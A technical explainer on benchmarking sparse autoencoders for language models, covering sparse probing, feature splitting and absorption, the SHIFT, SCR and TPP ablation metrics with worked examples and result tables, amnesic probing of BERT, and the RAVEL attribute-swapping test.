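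Class balance in sae-probes depends on the setting. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the documentation page for the Python package, recommends the "normal" setting for evaluating SAEs. The package's "scarcity" setting restricts the training data, and its "imbalance" setting changes the proportion of positive examples. The page's example runs the test at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with k = 1 and k = 16. SAEBench stores the defaults for each test in a configuration file, according to its package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Defaults can change between versions, so a write-up should state the version, the pooling method and the class balance of the data given to the probe.

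Chanin ran both protocols on the same four public SAEs. The accuracies below are averages over five runs.

| SAE | SAEBench, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k latents | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
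| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.785 |

Moving from one latent to five adds 9 to 13 percentage points on the SAEBench tasks but only 3 to 4 on sae-probes. At k = 1, the Llama SAE ranks first on SAEBench but behind both Gemma SAEs on sae-probes. The protocols differ in their datasets, pooling and probe training, so the table doesn't show which of these is responsible. Scores from the two protocols therefore aren't comparable.

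### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a dictionary with five latents can detect French. The latent values in this example are invented, and each is an average over one text.

| Text | French? | A: French | B: French past tense | C: French recipes | D: contracts | E: cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news story | Yes | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French contract | Yes | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
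| French novel | Yes | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French recipe | Yes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| English news story | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English contract | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Spanish novel | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English recipe | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Mean, French** | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Mean, not French** | | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| **Absolute difference** | | 3.75 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

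A real test would use separate texts for scoring, but to keep the arithmetic short we can score the probe on the same eight.

With k = 1, the probe uses latent A. Any cut-off between 1 and 5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly and misses the French recipe, for an accuracy of 87.5%. With k = 2, the probe uses A and B. The French recipe and the English news story both have a value of zero on these two latents, so no choice of weights can separate them, and accuracy stays at 87.5%. With k = 3, the probe also uses C and classifies all eight texts correctly.

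A and C alone would have been enough. The ranking missed this pair because it scores latents one at a time, and B scores well by itself even though it adds nothing to A. The L1 penalty in sae-probes can give B a weight of zero, but it can't add C, which the ranking has already left out. Adaptive thresholding could find the better pair, since it starts with a probe that uses many latents together.

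The ranking also depends on the scale of each latent. If latent C had a value of 0.8 on the French recipe instead of 8, it would separate that recipe from the other texts equally well, but its mean difference would drop from 2 to 0.2, below that of the cooking latent. With k = 3 the probe would then use A, B and E, and it would still miss the French recipe, because the recipe's cooking value of 3 lies between the English texts' values of 0 and 5.

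The other scores show what kind of mistake the k = 1 probe makes. Its precision is 100%, since every text it classifies as French is French, but its recall is only 75%. F1 is 0.86. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may mean that a neuron represents something narrower than the concept, and the same reasoning applies to latents. They found a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Low precision with high recall suggests that the latent represents something broader than the concept or responds to several unrelated things.

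The AUC of latent A is 0.84. When the probe has only one input (k = 1), only the sign of the fitted weight affects AUC, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. AUC therefore measures the latent itself, while accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off.

### Choosing k and the pooling method

A small k is a stricter test of whether the dictionary has a latent for the concept. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1 because a concept is easiest to interpret when it corresponds to a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted good classifiers, so they mostly used k = 16 and k = 128. On average, larger k and SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary width made little difference.

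Additional latents can be irrelevant even if they improve the score. One task in sae-probes is to detect the phrase "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues examined the eight latents with the largest mean differences, one was for mentions of living rooms, but another was for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. They had a language model rank the eight by relevance and then tested smaller probes on texts that differed from the training data. Using only the most relevant latent increased the probe's AUC by 0.024. Doing the same on one other task increased AUC by 0.052. But a third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight latents, so no single value of k is right for every concept.

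The pooling method affects which latents the probe can use. If a "nurse" latent has a value of 10 on the word "nurse" in a 100-token biography and zero everywhere else, max pooling gives 10, mean pooling gives 0.1, and the last-token method gives 0 unless the text ends on that word. A latent for French, which is active throughout a French text, would work well with all three methods.

Mean pooling suits properties of a whole passage, such as language or topic, which make up much of SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues also tried max pooling and found mean pooling slightly more accurate on their tasks. Probing the last token tests whether the model has carried the information to the end of the text. This is closer to how most other probing studies work. A latent can fail this test even if it detects the concept perfectly where the concept appears.

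Both kinds of pooling over a whole text also lose information about individual tokens. After averaging, a narrow latent can look like a general one, as in the earlier example of separate latents for French nouns and French verbs. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues went back to their context neurons and recorded the activation on every token.

### Concepts spread over several latents

In the worked example, no single latent in the dictionary was active on all French texts and nothing else. This has two common causes in real SAEs.

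Feature splitting means that a dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller dictionary would have one broad latent. Instead of a latent for French, a wide dictionary might have separate latents for French news, French law and French fiction. Each may be perfectly understandable, but none of them can detect French on its own. Splitting becomes more common as dictionaries get wider, and the two Gemma-2-2B SAEs in the table above are consistent with it. At k = 1 on SAEBench, the SAE with 65k latents scores 3.4 percentage points lower than the one with 16k. At k = 5 the gap is only 1.9 points, as one would expect if the wider SAE had spread some concepts over more latents. (Other differences between the two SAEs, such as their sparsity, could also contribute.)

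The other reason is feature absorption, as in the earlier example of a mammal latent that ignores pigs. Latents A and C seem to be another case. A researcher who inspected A would see news, contracts and novels, and would reasonably label it "French" without realizing that it ignores recipes. This makes absorption harder to notice than splitting.

A rise in accuracy between k = 1 and a larger k doesn't prove that either has happened. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the concept may be a combination of others. A model could represent "living female soccer player" through separate features for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would do badly with one of these features and well with all three, even if each works as it should. Superposition can produce the same pattern in neurons, because several polysemantic neurons may reliably indicate a concept only as a group.

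Checking which latents are active together helps show how they are related. When latents represent different kinds of the same thing, such as different kinds of athlete, usually only one is active on a given example, as with A and C. Latents that represent parts of a combination should all be active at once. Redundant latents such as A and B are also active together, but either one alone does nearly as well as both.

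To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues use a concept with clear right answers, the first letter of a word. For each letter they train an ordinary probe, whose weights give a direction p, and run sparse probes with k from 1 to 10. The latent chosen at k = 1 counts as a main latent for that letter. They add the next latent too if it increases F1 by more than 0.03, on the grounds that this indicates splitting rather than absorption. Then, on test words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, they compute

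$$\text{absorption}=\frac{A}{A+M},\qquad M=\sum_{i\in S_{\text{main}}}a_i\,d_i\cdot p,\qquad A=\sum_{i\in S_{\text{abs}}}a_i\,d_i\cdot p$$

where a_i is a latent's activation value and d_i its direction. M is the amount that the main latents contribute to the ordinary probe's score, and A is the amount that comes from other latents pointing the same way. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others contribute 3, absorption on that word is 0.75. If the main latents already account for everything the ordinary probe detects, it is zero. SAEBench averages this over the words and reports one minus the result, so that higher is better.

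The formula depends on the latents' directions, which a sparse probe does not use. In the worked example, the activation values show that C is active where A is not. To find out whether C has absorbed "French", the researcher would have to check whether C's direction increases the score of an ordinary probe for French.

### Interpreting a high score at k = 1

A high score at k = 1 means that one latent, with a suitable cut-off, separates the positive examples from the negative ones in this dataset. This gives the researcher a specific latent to examine and is some evidence that the SAE has learned the concept without supervision. The strength of that evidence depends on how the score compares with a suitable baseline, since even dictionaries of random directions can score well above chance.

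A high probe score doesn't mean that the latent represents only the probed concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it was active. Most of the others were section headings. Headings were rare in the negative examples, which came from all kinds of other text, so these false positives barely affected the score. One remedy is to add negative examples that resemble the concept and rerun the probe. It also helps to look at ordinary and weak activations, because the strongest ones can all come from the same narrow context.

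The chosen latent may not be the only one carrying the concept. If two latents are equally good, the ranking picks the one with the larger mean difference. To find the others, a researcher can exclude each chosen latent and repeat the procedure until accuracy drops to that of an uninformative latent. The number of rounds is a rough estimate of how many latents would have to be removed before the concept became hard to detect.

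Even then, the probe uses only the latents' activation values, so two SAEs with identical encoders but different decoder directions would get the same sparse probing score. Deleting a latent subtracts its direction from the model's activation, so the effect of a deletion could be completely different in the two SAEs. Measuring that effect requires a test that also uses the directions.

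## Running a targeted probe perturbation

TPP, which measures the effect of deleting latents, grew out of SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for repairing biased classifiers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT to stop a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, even when no training example separates the cue from the right answer.

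### Deleting a cue by hand

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could therefore label the training set perfectly by detecting gender and ignoring profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so detecting gender and detecting profession gave different results on it.

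SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each latent were zero, and keep the most influential latents. Here there were 67, from SAEs at many points in the model.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each latent and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. Some of these, for example, promoted female-associated words in women's biographies.
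3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero as the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

The table gives accuracies on the balanced test set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

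| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The person choosing the latents had no gender labels, but did as well overall as a method that used the labels, and better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

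The SAEs may have needed to learn less about gender than this suggests. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and compared ablations at different places. Ablating latents only in the embedding, where a token's vector depends only on the token, raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% when using all sixteen SAEs. Latents for individual words, presumably ones like "she" and "his", were therefore enough for most of the improvement. An Alignment Forum post makes the same claim in its title, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*.

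### Spurious correlation removal

A benchmark for hundreds of SAEs can't depend on a person reading dozens of latents for each one, so in the same 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score, spurious correlation removal (SCR). They also used only one SAE, at the layer where the probe takes its input. With a TopK SAE at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, profession accuracy rose to 90%, slightly higher than with the sixteen older SAEs.

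They tried two ways of replacing the person. The first ranks latents by their effect on the biased probe and has a language model discard those related to the intended concept. The second trains another probe on the unwanted cue, such as gender, and ablates the latents with the largest effects on that probe. SAEBench uses the second method. It requires labels for the cue, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage, but this matters little if the goal is to evaluate a dictionary rather than repair a classifier.

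The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended concept, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that concept. A score of 0 means that the ablation didn't help, and 1 means that it did as well as unbiased training. If the ablation makes the probe worse, the score is negative. Applying the formula to the SHIFT results above gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

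SCR only works if the biased probe has learned something about both gender and profession. In a balanced test set, gender and profession give the same answer for half the texts and opposite answers for the rest. On the second half, every prediction is right about one and wrong about the other, so the two accuracies can't average more than 75%. A probe that is 95% accurate on gender can therefore be at most 55% accurate on profession.

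Which signal dominates depends on the model and on how the researcher trains the probe. In Pythia-70M, the probe for professors and nurses was 77% accurate on gender and 72% on profession, and the best ablation changed these to 52% and 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe started at 64% on gender and 86% on profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore removed the profession signal instead, which raised gender accuracy to 83%. When they trained the Gemma probe with large batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%, so they used smaller batches to get a more even mix of the two signals. An SCR score thus depends partly on probe-training choices unrelated to the SAE.

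SCR also needs texts with two independent labels, such as profession and gender, from which a researcher can build a biased training set. Few datasets have two such labels, so Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP to work with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes.

### The steps of TPP

SAEBench runs TPP on two datasets with five classes each. The Bias in Bios classes are accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The Amazon reviews classes are toys and games, phones and accessories, industrial and scientific products, musical instruments, and electronics. SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens.

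1. Train an ordinary probe for each class on the model's activations. The positive examples come from that class and the negative examples are a random mix of the other classes. Record each probe's test accuracy, A_j.
2. Score every latent for every class with the attribution formula below.
3. For class i, take the N latents with the highest scores.
4. Set those latents to zero, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error.
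5. Test every probe on the changed activations without retraining any of them. Call the accuracy of probe j after the ablation for class i A_ij.
6. Subtract the average drop in the other probes from the drop in the target probe, and average the result over the classes.

With m classes, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[(A_i-A_{ii})-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(A_j-A_{ij})\Big]$$

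As in the earlier French example, the ablation subtracts only what the chosen latents contribute. The new activation is

$$x'=x-\sum_{a\in L_i} z_a d_a$$

where L_i is the set of latents chosen for class i, z_a is a latent's activation value and d_a its direction. If step 4 left the error out, an SAE with poor reconstructions could damage all the probes before anyone had removed a concept.

The attribution score of latent a for class c is

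$$I(a,c)=(d_a\cdot w_c)\,(m_a^{+}-m_a^{-})$$

Here w_c is the weight vector of the probe for class c, and the two means are the latent's average activation on texts in the class and on texts outside it. The dot product is how much one unit of the latent adds to the probe's score. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the French latent had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the French probe had weights (0.5, 1, 0), so the dot product is 1.1. The latent's activation was 3, so zeroing it should lower the score by 3.3, which matches the drop from 1.4 to −1.9 in that example.

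The attribution uses the difference in means because a latent can have a large effect on the probe's score without helping to separate the classes. If the French latent averages 3 on French texts and 0.2 on others, its attribution is 1.1 × (3 − 0.2) = 3.08. A latent that averages 3 on both groups has an attribution of zero because it shifts their average scores equally.

Marks and colleagues had to approximate the effects of their latents, because an ablation early in the model passes through later layers before it reaches the classifier. In TPP the probe is linear and is applied to the same layer as the SAE, so the dot product gives the exact change in the probe's score. However, TPP measures accuracy, which changes only when a score crosses zero, so the N latents with the highest attributions may not be the N whose removal would reduce the probe's accuracy the most.

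SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of their attribution, but TPP keeps the sign because Karvonen and colleagues wanted only latents that actively contribute to the target class. A positive attribution doesn't guarantee this. A latent for dentists might lower the accountant probe's score and be more active on texts that aren't about accountants. Both factors would then be negative and their product positive, so the latent could be selected for accountants. Ablating it would probably damage the dentist probe too. An implementation can exclude such latents by replacing any negative difference in means with zero before multiplying.

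### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Class 1 is dentists, class 2 is attorneys and class 3 is accountants. Each row after the first gives the accuracies of all three probes after ablating the N latents chosen for one class.

| Ablation | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Accountant probe | Target drop | Average other drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | | | |
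| Dentist latents | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.235 |
| Attorney latents | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Accountant latents | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.185 |

The TPP score is the average of the three gaps, (0.235 + 0.085 + 0.185) / 3 = 0.168.

Ablating the attorney latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 6 percentage points, the largest side effect in the table. Some of the attorney latents therefore also matter for recognising accountants. Ablating the accountant latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by only 1 point.

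TPP gives the same score to several kinds of damage to the accountant probe, so the researcher can find out more by checking which mistakes the probe now makes. If it misses accountants it used to recognise, at least one of the ablated latents was active on their biographies. That latent could represent a sensible concept, such as "has clients" or "works in an office", even though TPP counts the damage against the SAE. It could also respond to both attorneys and accountants for no obvious reason. If the probe instead starts labelling attorneys as accountants, the ablated latents may respond only to attorneys. In that case, the probe was using them as evidence that a text was not about an accountant.

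The leak lowers the score by only 0.01. Without it, the attorney gap would be 0.115 and the score 0.178. The attorney gap is low mainly because the ablation lowered the attorney probe's accuracy by only 12 points. In general, a single leak of size δ lowers the score by δ/(m(m − 1)). With SAEBench's five classes, a leak of 6 points between two of them would lower it by just 0.003. TPP can therefore miss a serious overlap between two concepts if the others are well separated, so a researcher who cares about a particular pair should look at the full table of accuracies.

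### Differences between published descriptions

Not all published formulas for TPP match the one above. The 2024 paper uses maxima instead of averages, subtracting the largest change in accuracy among the other probes from the largest change among the target probes. Each change is the accuracy after the ablation minus the accuracy before it, so a drop is negative. In the worked example, the score is −0.12 − (−0.01) = −0.11. Taken literally, the formula selects the smallest drop in each group, so it uses the weakest ablation and ignores the worst leak. If the formula is meant to use the sizes of the drops, the score would be 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, which would ignore every class except the most successful one.

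The appendix to the SAEBench paper by Karvonen and colleagues replaces the maxima with means but keeps the order of subtraction. This gives −0.168 for the example, although their published scores are positive when the ablation works as intended. Chanin describes the score as the target probe's drop minus the average drop in the other probes, averaged over the classes, which gives +0.168.

SAEBench saves a results file for each SAE, and these files also use the positive, averaged version. For N = 20, an April 2025 file on Hugging Face lists an average intended drop of 0.2787 and an average unintended drop of 0.1704. The total it lists is the difference, 0.1083.

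The descriptions also differ on what the probes take as input. The SAEBench paper describes probes trained on the model's activations, while Chanin's appendix describes probes trained on SAE latents, with four professions rather than five. The SAEBench description is almost certainly correct for the benchmark as it runs. The attribution formula takes the dot product of a latent's direction and the probe's weights, which only makes sense if the probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation. Chanin also found that shuffling the latents' directions makes TPP collapse, but those directions would not affect a probe that took latents as input. The April 2025 file has results for five professions. The figure of four may come from Chanin's own version of TPP for synthetic data, which uses groups of four.

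A probe trained on activations can use information in the SAE's reconstruction error, which is unavailable to a probe trained on latents. Ablating latents leaves this error in place. If an SAE fails to capture half of the information about a profession, the probe may still work after every relevant latent is ablated, and the TPP score will be low. This seems like the right result for a test of whether a concept can be removed through the dictionary.

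### The 2024 results

Karvonen and colleagues first ran TPP on Pythia-70M and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 latents. They compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with standard ReLU SAEs, and on Gemma the first two clearly did better. They trained the TopK and standard SAEs themselves on the same 200 million tokens, so that comparison is fairly well controlled. The JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope, so differences in training could explain some of their advantage.

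Average scores increased during training. TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final TPP score after a tenth of training, while standard SAEs took almost a third of training to do so. SCR also rose early, reaching 85% of its final score on average after the first tenth. One would expect this pattern from a good metric, but Chanin later found that TPP can fall with further training.

The best sparsity differed considerably between the two metrics. For SCR on Gemma, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did best at an L0 between 20 and 100. Karvonen and colleagues said the relationship between TPP and L0 needed more investigation.

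They were also concerned that TPP might reward latents that nobody could interpret. To check, they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet five texts that strongly activated each latent and the five tokens that latent promoted most. Claude rated how related the latent was to each concept from 0 to 4. They then recalculated the scores using only latents with a rating of at least 1. The correlation between scores with and without the filter was 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SCR.

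This is good evidence that the filter makes little difference to how SAEs compare, which justifies leaving it out of SAEBench. It is weaker evidence that the ablated latents match the concepts. A latent could get a rating of 1 if none of its texts were directly about the concept and a few tokens were distantly related to it. One example in the prompt gives a latent for television and broadcasting the maximum rating of 4 for "filmmaker". Agreement with human ratings was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation could also come largely from the gap between standard SAEs and the newer designs, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the filter affects comparisons between similar SAEs.

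The filter clearly mattered in one case. Without it, an untrained standard SAE with random weights scored relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activation. With so many active, some will by chance have directions close to the probe's weights, and deleting them lowers the probe's accuracy even though they don't represent anything. Once training had made the SAE sparser, scores with and without the filter began to correlate. This is another reason to compare TPP scores only between SAEs with similar L0s.

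### Choosing N

There is no correct value of N, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept such as "dentist". In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues increased N until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs, and found that larger models needed a larger N. This is a practical way to make the metric informative, but it doesn't show that those differences are the ones that matter. An early version of the evaluation code, *sae eval*, instead ablated every latent whose effect was above a threshold. The number of ablated latents can then vary with the concept, but two SAEs with the same score may have needed very different numbers of ablations.

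The SAEBench paper tests N from 5 to 500 and focuses on 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to inspect. They found that architectures compare similarly for N between 5 and 50, but not at 500. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. A TPP score therefore can't be interpreted without its N.

Small values of N usually give scores close to zero. These are Chanin's averages over five runs for the four public SAEs compared earlier on sparse probing.

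| SAE | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.345 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k latents | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.127 |

An ordinary probe can use many sources of information at once. Suppose twenty latents each add 0.4 to the dentist probe's score on a typical dentist's biography, and the probe's bias is −4. The score is 20 × 0.4 − 4 = 4. Deleting two latents lowers it to 3.2, so the probe still classifies the biography as a dentist's. The score reaches zero only after ten deletions. Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same for the first few deletions and then fall quickly, even if each deletion removes the same amount of information.

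The same Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16k latents reaches 87% sparse probing accuracy with five latents, but deleting ten latents per class gives a TPP of only 0.037. The two tests use somewhat different tasks, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a concept can be easy to read from a few latents and still be hard to remove by deleting a few.

On a balanced test set, a probe with 95% accuracy can lose only about 45 points before it is no better than guessing. If N is so large that the target probe gets close to that limit, further ablations mostly damage the other probes. The April 2025 results file, for a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, shows this in one dataset but not in the other.

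| N | Professions: target drop | Professions: other drop | Professions: gap | Products: target drop | Products: other drop | Products: gap | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.106 | 0.108 |
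| 50 | 0.455 | 0.367 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| 100 | 0.467 | 0.380 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 0.047 | 0.300 | 0.193 |
| 500 | 0.469 | 0.402 | 0.068 | 0.421 | 0.092 | 0.329 | 0.198 |

At N = 20 the two datasets have almost the same gap, 0.110 and 0.106, but for opposite reasons, which the single TPP score of 0.108 does not show. Ablating the latents for a profession nearly destroys its probe's accuracy, but also lowers the accuracy of the other professions' probes by 32 points on average. In the terms that Karvonen and colleagues use, these latents are nearly complete but poorly isolated. Ablating the latents for a product category does little harm to the other categories' probes, but lowers the target probe's accuracy by only 13 points, so these latents are well isolated but incomplete.

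The best N also differs between the datasets. For professions the gap is largest at N = 5 and then shrinks, while for products it is still growing at N = 500. A small N doesn't always produce a score near zero, since deleting two latents gives a gap of 0.180 for professions.

Results also vary by class. SAEBench lists its five professions alphabetically. If the class numbers in the file follow that order, ablating five latents for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 43 points and the other probes' accuracy by 11. For attorneys, the drops are 34 and 24 points. Attorneys' biographies may have more in common with those of the other professions than dentists' biographies do, or the SAE may have learned worse latents for attorneys.

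Anyone reporting a TPP score should therefore give the target probe's drop in accuracy and the average drop in the other probes separately, for each dataset and for several values of N. They should also report the baseline accuracies, which limit how far each probe's accuracy can fall, and the probe training settings. SAEBench uses a batch size of 16 and an L1 penalty of 0.001, and Chanin notes that changing either changes the score.

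## Checking whether the model itself uses the feature

TPP measures how an ablation affects the researcher's own probes, and it doesn't involve the model's later layers. If someone replaced the weights in layers 13 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B with random numbers, the model would write gibberish, but the TPP and sparse probing scores at layer 12 would stay the same.

To find out whether the model relies on a concept, the researcher has to run the later layers and look at the output.

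### A direction that only the probe reads

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the French latent had direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deleting the latent changed the activation from (3.4, 1.2, 0.5) to (1.6, −1.2, 0.5), and the French probe no longer classified the French contract as French.

Suppose the next layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix M with rows (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both rows are at right angles to d. Before the deletion the layer receives (2, 0.5), and after it the layer receives (2, 0.5) again. In general,

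$$M(x - z\,d) = Mx - z\,Md = Mx \quad \text{whenever } Md = 0$$

where z is the latent's activation value. If the same holds for every later layer and for the final step that turns the stream into word predictions, deleting the French latent can't change a single prediction. If M instead had a row equal to d, that input would fall from 3 to 0 and the model might behave very differently. TPP gives both models the same score.

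(Real transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it, so a deletion would have a slight effect even in the first model. Exact right angles are also unlikely after training. The realistic case is a direction that later layers read only faintly.)

Karvonen and colleagues mention the option of moving the probe to a later layer than the SAE. The layers in between would then have to run, and the score would show whether they pass the concept on, although it would still come from the researcher's probe.

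### What probing research found

This problem predates SAEs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of work on ordinary probes, calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. It describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy altered a model's training data so that every example had the same value for some linguistic property. If every training sentence were in the past tense, for instance, knowing the tense could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the model's activations.

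Other experiments in the review were more favorable to probes. In one, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model's predictions barely changed on ordinary text but improved on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found information the model uses. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model uses a feature.

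Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a general way to settle it: remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its own task. They studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in hidden words, and six kinds of grammatical or name label. For each property, they did the following:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's activations.
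2. Project the activations so that the directions this classifier reads disappear.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results, in percent, for the last layer of BERT with no words hidden. Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal.

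| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
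| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect the start and end of phrases far better than guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt prediction was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the phrase results alone show that a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't need at that point.

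The evidence on dependency relations (a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object) is weaker than it looks. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%.

With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about a point, and removing them from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in the middle layers and no longer use them by the end. Calling a feature "unused" therefore means only that the model doesn't use it from the tested layer onwards, for the tested task.

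Amnesic probing also has a stricter standard for removal than TPP. TPP never retrains its probes, so a probe may fail once one direction is removed even though a new probe could still detect the concept in another direction.

### Swapping latents between entities

The RAVEL test in SAEBench tries to change one fact about an entity without changing others. It changes latents while the model is running and reads the answer from the model's own completions. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the test as a benchmark for interpretability methods in general, using Llama2-7B.

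Karvonen and colleagues test whether they can change individual attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. For example, to change the country of Paris, they encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copy some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris. They decode the result, put it back into the residual stream, and have the model complete a sentence about Paris. If the swap works, the model's completions place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

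A trained mask selects which latents to copy. It starts with a continuous value for each latent, so that ordinary training can adjust it, and ends with a yes or no for each. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 more. Half of the training examples reward changing the target attribute, and the other half reward preserving the other attributes.

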